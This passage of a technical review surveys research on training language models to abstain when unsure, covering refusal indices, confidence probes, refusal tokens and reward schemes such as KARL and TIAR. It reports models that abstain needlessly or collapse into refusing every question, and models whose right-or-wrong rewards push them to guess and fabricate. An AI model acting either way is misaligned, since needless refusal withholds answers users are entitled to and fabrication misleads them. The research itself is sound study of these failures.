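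Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, found a related weakness in existing models without training any. Their Refusal Index measures whether a model abstains most readily on the questions it is most likely to get wrong:

$$\text{RI} = \text{Corr}\big(\text{rank}(r_i),\, \text{rank}(w_i)\big).$$

Here $r_i$ is the model's probability of abstaining on question $i$, and $w_i$ is its probability of answering wrongly if it has to answer. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the two probabilities are unrelated. To estimate the index, the researchers let the model abstain on a first pass, then made it answer the questions it had skipped. They fitted a standard statistical model of two correlated variables to the resulting counts.

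Five open models averaged 0.48 on questions about Wikipedia facts that they had to answer from memory. The average fell to 0.24 when half of the questions came with contradictory passages, and to 0.32 when half came with passages that lacked the answer. Models that judge their own memory fairly well may therefore judge a passage poorly.

The index also helps to distinguish how readily a model abstains from how well it chooses when to abstain. Pan and colleagues used four prompts that encouraged different amounts of abstention. The index typically varied by about 9% of its average, while the other measures varied by 19% to 47%. Asking a model to be more careful mostly changed how often it abstained and did little to improve its choices. Larger or more accurate models did not reliably score higher, and the model's developer was a better predictor of its score.

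Even this index can give a high score to a model that rarely answers. By the same calculation, the invented model B would score about 0.75, and model C would score a perfect 1 because all four of its answers were right. Any score for the quality of abstention therefore needs to be reported with coverage.

### Leaving the decision to a separate estimate

A developer can also use selective answering, in which the model answers every question and a separate program withholds the answers that seem unreliable. The program scores the model's confidence, perhaps with semantic entropy, and replaces any answer that scores below a threshold with an abstention. Moving the threshold changes coverage without retraining.

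Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, argue that this is the standard abstention training has to beat, and that a fair comparison needs equal coverage. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy, and another answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first gives far fewer wrong answers, but the second might be just as accurate if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

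At a given coverage $c$, a method can reduce the share of wrong answers only by answering better or by choosing better which answers to withhold. The researchers separated these two effects with the identity

$$\text{risk} = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

Risk is the share of attempted answers that are wrong, and $r_0$ is the original model's risk when it answers everything. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of wrong answers that training turned right, divided by the number of questions attempted. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of abstentions that were on questions the original model got wrong.

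They applied this to TruthRL, which trains abstention with reinforcement learning. With Qwen 2.5 7B on TriviaQA, TruthRL attempted 72.7% of the questions and got 16.2% of those wrong. At the same coverage, the original model with semantic entropy got 22.1% wrong. $G_{\text{dis}}$ was almost identical, at 86.2% for TruthRL and 86.8% for semantic entropy. Nearly all of the difference came from TruthRL's $G_{\text{ans}}$ of 6.1 points, so training had improved the answers, not the choice of when to abstain.

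This suggested training a model for accuracy, with no reward for abstaining, and adding a confidence estimate afterwards. The researchers tried two estimates, semantic entropy and a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. The table gives the average risk across three models and three sets of factual questions.

| Method | At R-Tuning's coverage | At TruthRL's coverage |
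|---|---|---|
| Abstention training | 29.0% | 26.9% |
| Original model, semantic entropy | 23.6% | 31.3% |
| Original model, probe | 24.8% | 31.5% |
| Accuracy training, semantic entropy | 22.8% | 27.4% |
| Accuracy training, probe | 20.9% | 26.0% |

In the first column, R-Tuning did worse than its own starting model did when a confidence threshold was applied. But this version of R-Tuning keeps the true answer and adds "I am unsure", so it still trained the model to state facts it didn't know. R-Tuning might have done better with "I don't know" as the target.

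The results are much closer against TruthRL. Across three settings of TruthRL's reward for abstaining, accuracy training with a probe had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, by an average of 1.5 points. All of that advantage came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. On the other two models, the probe method was slightly worse than TruthRL on average.

Selective answering also has practical drawbacks. In these tests, semantic entropy needed ten extra answers per question. A probe takes little compute to run, but it needs graded answers for training and access to the model's internal activity. The developer also has to refit it whenever the model changes. Accuracy training weakened some of Llama's confidence signals, although a refitted probe still worked well. One score per answer was enough in these tests because all the answers were short. A biography with one doubtful date would need a score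 for each claim and some way to rewrite the sentence. A model trained on partial abstentions can abstain on just the date as it writes.

### Setting the rate after training

The strongest objection to abstention training is that each trained model has only one answer rate. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining had little effect on coverage, which differed by less than 5 percentage points across the three settings in eight of nine cases. Adding a confidence threshold to such a model can only reduce coverage further, because it can't restore answers where the model has already abstained.

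This limitation isn't inherent in training on demonstrations. Cheng and colleagues' multi-threshold model already let users choose how cautious it should be. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, describe a more flexible method. They put a special token at the start of every target answer, one kind for declining and another for responding. The fine-tuned model then predicts this token before it writes anything else, and the developer can set the rule

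$$\text{decline if } P(\text{decline token} \mid \text{prompt}) > T.$$

Lowering the threshold $T$ makes the model decline more often. In the paper's example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. The model responds that H. G. Wells wrote it when the threshold is low, but answers that Orwell wrote it in 1952 when the threshold is high.

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ordinary conversations, about 10,000 examples of declining, and about 1,000 contrast examples, which resemble requests the model should decline but have proper answers. Changing the threshold changed the rates of both correct and needless refusals over a wide range. With contrast examples in the data, the trade-off between the two was better than for a model trained without the tokens. They also trained a separate token for each of five reasons for declining. A developer could therefore make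 a model more cautious about unanswerable questions without making it refuse more requests on safety grounds.

A threshold on the token still can't improve the order in which the model ranks questions. If contradictory or outdated labels have taught the model to doubt the wrong questions, changing $T$ only trades one kind of error for the other. The model also produces the token before it writes an answer, whereas semantic entropy and a probe can use the answers themselves. But the token needs no extra samples or second program. The main test covered harmful and badly formed requests as well as missing knowledge, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues didn't include refusal tokens in their comparison. It therefore isn't clear which approach works better for facts a model has never learned.

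### What a low guessing rate can hide

A developer can also measure a model's guessing rate, which is its number of wrong answers divided by its total number of wrong answers and abstentions. Invented models A, B and C would score 100%, 27% and 0%. A low rate can come from good judgement or from abstaining too much, because each answer a model needlessly withholds adds an abstention without adding a wrong answer. The rate alone therefore can't show how well a model recognizes the limits of its knowledge.

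Readers also can't infer the training method from the rate. Abstention examples, rewards that penalize wrong answers, and a separate confidence filter could each produce a low rate. A high rate might mean that later training removed abstentions the model had learned from demonstrations.

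## How abstention examples work with reinforcement learning

A model that has learned to say "I don't know" from SFT demonstrations usually goes on to reinforcement learning. Whether it keeps abstaining depends largely on how the reward for an abstention compares with the rewards for right and wrong answers.

### The threshold in a reward

Rewards set a threshold for answering, just as the cost of a wrong answer does when a developer labels questions. If a right answer earns $c$ points, a wrong one loses $w$ and an abstention earns $a$, a model that is right with probability $p$ gains by answering when

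$$p > \frac{a+w}{c+w}.$$

If a right answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 3 and an abstention earns 0, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above 60%. At 70%, answering gains an average of 0.5 points, and at 50% it loses an average of 0.5.

Many rewards and tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so the threshold for answering is zero. Even a guess at an obscure athlete's birth date, with a 1 in 11,000 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know", because a wrong guess loses no points.

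*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep fabricating because developers optimize them for tests that don't reward abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but an abstention may still score lower than a decent answer containing made-up facts.

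They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions of existing tests. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0 and a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$. With these values, the formula gives a threshold of exactly $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3.) A single model can adapt to every target if the test states its penalty, whereas with an unstated penalty, a model that abstains often will do better under some penalties and one that rarely abstains will do better under others.

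Kalai and colleagues also offer a reason why base models guess before any reward training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no learnable pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated base model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This supports the suspicion that demonstrations reinforce an existing habit. Later training can in principle remove the habit, since a system that answered from a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would never fabricate.

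The proposal has limits, some of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. It treats all errors as equally serious and does not account for hedged or partial answers. The argument for it is also theoretical and depends on developers training models to do what the tests reward. Other researchers have since tested the effect of such rewards directly.

### What right-or-wrong rewards do to abstention

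In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct with reinforcement learning on 19,200 factual questions from Natural Questions. The prompt told the models to answer "I don't know" if they were uncertain. Before training, Llama abstained on 6.0% of the test questions and Qwen on 32.5%. After training with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, neither model abstained. Both gave more right answers, but Qwen's wrong answers also rose, from 44.5% to 63.0%. Meta's training recipe for Llama 3 had included abstention examples, so training with this reward probably removed behavior that Llama had learned from demonstrations.

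Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found the same effect with maths problems. They took about 40,000 competition problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of them unanswerable, for instance by deleting a key condition. In one, somebody writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver has to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The altered version doesn't give enough information about which numbers were on the board, but a model trained with ordinary rewards assumed there were 18 and answered 37.

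Training on the original problems alone cut abstention for all four models in the study. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, for example, abstained on 30% of a set of human-written unanswerable problems before training and 8% after. The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with altered ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. Each cell in the table gives the result without the altered problems, then with them.

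| Model | Abstained, unanswerable maths | Abstained, unanswerable factual questions | Right, school maths (GSM8K) | Right, competition maths (AMC 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B base | 1% / 81% | 1% / 94% | 90% / 88% | 55% / 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 8% / 85% | 9% / 99% | 90% / 85% | 57% / 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% / 4% | 16% / 35% | 80% / 80% | 57% / 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% / 79% | 1% / 70% | 83% / 79% | 15% / 12% |

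A modest change in the training data restored abstention in the three larger models and slightly lowered their accuracy. The smallest model did not abstain reliably until altered problems made up 30% of its training data.

Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge, but the evidence for this is weaker. The factual test contained only questions that nobody could answer, such as where all aliens are, so a model that had stopped answering factual questions altogether would have scored 100%. On solvable problems, wrong answers and abstentions both earned zero reward, so a model that recognized a problem as solvable could only gain by guessing. This reward trains a model to spot flawed questions, which is a different skill from knowing when its own memory is unreliable.

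*AbstentionBench* covers a wider range of questions, including more than 35,000 that call for abstention. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained on 24% fewer of these questions, on average, than the models they came from. Both had learned to reason by imitating written traces, not from rewards, so the result suggests that demonstrations that always end in an answer can also make models abstain less.

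The benchmark's evidence on rewards comes from Tülu 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. Abstention improved on most kinds of question during SFT and DPO, then got worse after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trained the model on maths and following precise instructions. Abstention on questions with missing context had already dropped sharply during SFT, perhaps because the demonstrations contained few such questions.

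The reasoning models often detected the problem but still gave definite final answers. They expressed more uncertainty in their reasoning than in those answers. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable maths problems but no better, and sometimes worse, at abstaining. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to act on the distinction.

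*AbstentionBench* tested models from 2024 and early 2025, but the problem persisted in later ones. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 on parts of the benchmark. The three models abstained on only 62% to 68% of maths problems that lacked necessary information.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce abstention. In the tests by Becker and colleagues, OLMo 3 7B abstained slightly more often after its final stage of reinforcement learning than before it. The effect presumably depends on which questions the training includes and what it rewards.

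### Getting the first abstentions

As Goldberg pointed out, rewards can't reinforce an abstention that the model never produces. The reason is clearest in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of these experiments. For each question, the model samples a group of $G$ answers, often eight. Each answer gets an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

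where $r_i$ is its reward and std is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If no answer in the group is an abstention, the reward for abstaining has no effect.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* with Granite 3.3 2B, a small IBM model. Given open-ended maths questions and the option of saying "I don't know", the model said it 0.03% of the time. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight answers would contain an abstention.

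The experiment compared reinforcement learning alone with two versions that began with supervised fine-tuning on abstention examples. One version replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know", and the other replaced only the answers to questions the model had got wrong. During reinforcement learning, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 point, and the reward for abstaining varied. The table gives outcomes per 100 maths problems.

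| Training | Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.0 | 54.0 | 0.03 |
| Rewards only | −0.25 | 66.0 | 34.0 | 0 |
| SFT with random abstentions, then rewards | −0.5 | 35.0 | 26.0 | 39.0 |
| SFT with abstentions on its own errors, then rewards | −0.5 | 21.3 | 33.7 | 44.4 |

The demonstrations solved the starting problem but greatly reduced the number of right answers. The version with random abstentions gave 8 fewer wrong answers than the model trained only with rewards, but also 31 fewer right ones. It averaged about −0.11 points per problem under its own reward, while the model trained only with rewards would have averaged 0.32 under the same scoring, without ever abstaining. The test used only about 100 problems, but the gap in right answers is too large to be chance.

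Jha and colleagues think the SFT stage contained too many abstentions. After that stage, the model trained on its own errors abstained about 60% of the time, and reinforcement learning didn't correct this. They suggest limiting abstentions to 10–30% of the examples, depending on the method. Placing abstentions at random also seems a poor choice, since the control experiment by Kang and colleagues showed that it doesn't teach a model when to abstain.

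A low starting abstention rate can have lasting effects even if it isn't zero. *Mem-π* (2026) describes an agent that learns when to generate guidance from memory and when to produce an abstain token instead. When the token's probability started near zero, the abstention rate rose slowly to about 21% and never reached that of a version that started near 50%, which settled within about 100 training steps.

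Some models abstain often enough to begin reinforcement learning without demonstrations. *Abstain-R1* started from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, which abstained on 9.4% of unanswerable questions. Reinforcement learning without the SFT stage raised this to 65.1%, nearly as high as the 68.1% reached with SFT first. A prompt can also supply the first abstentions. Adding five worked examples to the prompt, only one of them with an unanswerable question, raised the original model's abstention rate to 59.2%. A developer should therefore measure how often the model abstains during sampling before deciding whether it needs demonstrations.

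The order of training matters too. In one experiment, Gao, Huang and colleagues used right-or-wrong rewards for the first half of training and then began rewarding abstention on questions the model couldn't answer. By then the model had stopped abstaining, so its samples contained no abstentions to reward, and its final abstention rate was zero.

### When training collapses into constant abstention

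Rewards for abstaining can also make a model abstain too often. Jha and colleagues trained two models on multiple-choice medical questions, with "I don't know" as a fifth option and no SFT stage. The table gives right answers, wrong answers and abstentions per 100 questions, and the threshold implied by each reward.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
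| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

At a threshold of 25%, a random guess among the four real options breaks even, and neither model abstained. At 65%, Qwen gave about 13 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones than at 25%, and Granite abstained on every question.

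The reward partly explains Granite's behaviour. Before training, Granite got about 47% of the questions right. At either of the two higher thresholds, a model with that accuracy would earn the most by always abstaining if it couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. But Granite could tell them apart to some extent, since 71% of the few answers it gave at the 50% threshold were right, and constant abstention made no use of that ability.

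These models responded strongly to the reward for abstaining, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that changing that reward in TruthRL barely affected coverage. The reward alone evidently doesn't determine how cautious a model becomes.

Gao, Huang and colleagues trace one kind of collapse to the way GRPO calculates advantages. They used TruthRL's reward, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. In a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, the mean reward is −0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the abstention has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong answer about −0.4. These advantages would not change if an abstention earned only 0.05 points more than a wrong answer, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap.

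Among the groups that affected abstention, the most common kind contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, these groups pushed the model to abstain before it had learned to answer more questions correctly. In one run with small batches, Llama soon abstained on every question. All eight rewards in each group were then equal, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped. The cancelling of the gap may also explain a result in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which covers agents that search for information. Without SFT first, a reward of just 0.05 for abstaining led the agents to abstain on 99.9% of questions. After an SFT stage, raising this reward didn't cause the same collapse. It increased the agents' precision but severely reduced their accuracy.

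To avoid the trap, KARL makes the reward for abstaining depend on whether any of the group's eight answers is right. If at least one is right, the model loses a point for each abstention as well as for each wrong answer. If none is right, each abstention earns a point. In the first half of training, half of the questions use right-or-wrong rewards instead, which encourages the model to answer. The table gives right answers, wrong answers and abstentions per 100 questions from Natural Questions.

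| Training | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0 |
| Fixed reward of 1, 0 or −1 | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

With KARL, both models gave more right answers than before training and far fewer wrong ones. Part of the difference between KARL and the fixed reward comes from KARL's lower threshold for answering, which produces more right answers and more wrong ones. If the other seven answers in a group are all attempts, abstaining earns a point only when all seven are wrong. This has probability $(1-p)^7$, where $p$ is the chance that an attempt is right. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward when $p$ exceeds about 20%, compared with 50% under the fixed reward.

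Whether KARL is better therefore depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, KARL scores 26.0 for Llama and the fixed reward 23.4, but for Qwen KARL scores 2.1 and the fixed reward 6.8. KARL also needs hard questions in its training data. When Gao, Huang and colleagues trained Llama only on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, it abstained on just 0.5% of the test questions.

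TIAR, the method of Pan, Zhao and colleagues, adjusts the advantage of an abstention according to how hard the question is. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of the group's attempted answers that are right, TIAR adds $1 - 2\hat{p}$ to the advantage of each abstention. With one right answer in six attempts, the adjustment is +0.67, and with five it is −0.67. It is zero at 50%, so TIAR keeps the threshold of the fixed reward but encourages abstention more strongly below it and discourages abstention more strongly above it. TIAR applies the adjustment after the advantages are calculated, because changing the reward itself also weakened the signal for right answers on hard questions.

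The gains were small. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, TIAR beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 question sets, which is close to what chance would produce. Each result comes from a single run of 20 training steps. On one set, the adjustment lowered accuracy from 54% to 37% at 30% of its normal strength, but accuracy was 55% at full strength. Such swings suggest that much of the difference between versions is noise.

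Neither KARL nor TIAR lets the user choose the threshold. Pan, Zhao and colleagues describe a method by Wu and colleagues that does. The user states a risk level $t$ between 0 and 1, and the model earns 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t - 1$ for abstaining, which makes the threshold exactly $t$. This method applies the idea behind Kalai and colleagues' confidence targets to training.

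### What demonstrations still contribute

These experiments mostly support Schulman's view that demonstrations teach a model how to express doubt and rewards teach it when to do so. Rewards are better at teaching when because they apply to the model's current answers, whereas fixed "I don't know" labels go out of date as the model changes. Preference training on the Idk dataset also used the fine-tuned model's own answers, and it recovered many answers that SFT had taught the model to withhold.

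*Abstain-R1* directly compares training on more demonstrations with training on rewards. One version continued SFT on worked examples from a stronger model, and the other trained with rewards on the same questions for the same number of steps.

| Training after prompting alone | Right, answerable questions | Abstained, answerable questions | Abstained, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
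| SFT | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% |
| SFT with more demonstrations | 47.1% | 24.1% | 78.4% |
| SFT, then rewards | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

More demonstrations made the model abstain more on both answerable and unanswerable questions. Reinforcement learning balanced answering and abstaining better, but only because the reward penalized needless abstentions. Without that penalty, the model abstained on 36.2% of the answerable questions and got 46.1% of them right.

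Demonstrations helped most with the content of the abstentions. The model had to say what information was missing, and with SFT first it did so correctly for 55.1% of the unanswerable questions. With rewards alone, it did so for 8.5%, although it abstained almost as often. A useful explanation is much harder to find by trial and error than a fixed phrase. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a light SFT stage teaches the model to judge whether a problem is solvable before trying to solve it, and rewards then improve the decision to abstain.

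Abstention examples are probably also useful for teaching partial abstentions. KARL's reward puts each answer into one of three categories, and Gao, Huang and colleagues consider it less suited to long answers. A demonstration can show a model how to admit one gap in an otherwise confident biography, which this reward can't do. Kang and colleagues improved biographies with rewards, but they needed a separate reward model that scored unfamiliar claims cautiously.

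Later rewards that favour guessing can remove abstention that a model learned from demonstrations. To keep it, a developer has to make sure the later stages include questions where abstaining earns more than a wrong answer. If a stage that scores answers only as right or wrong has already removed abstention, the obvious way to restart it is to train on a small new set of abstention examples, though Gao, Huang and colleagues didn't try this in the run where the model failed to recover.
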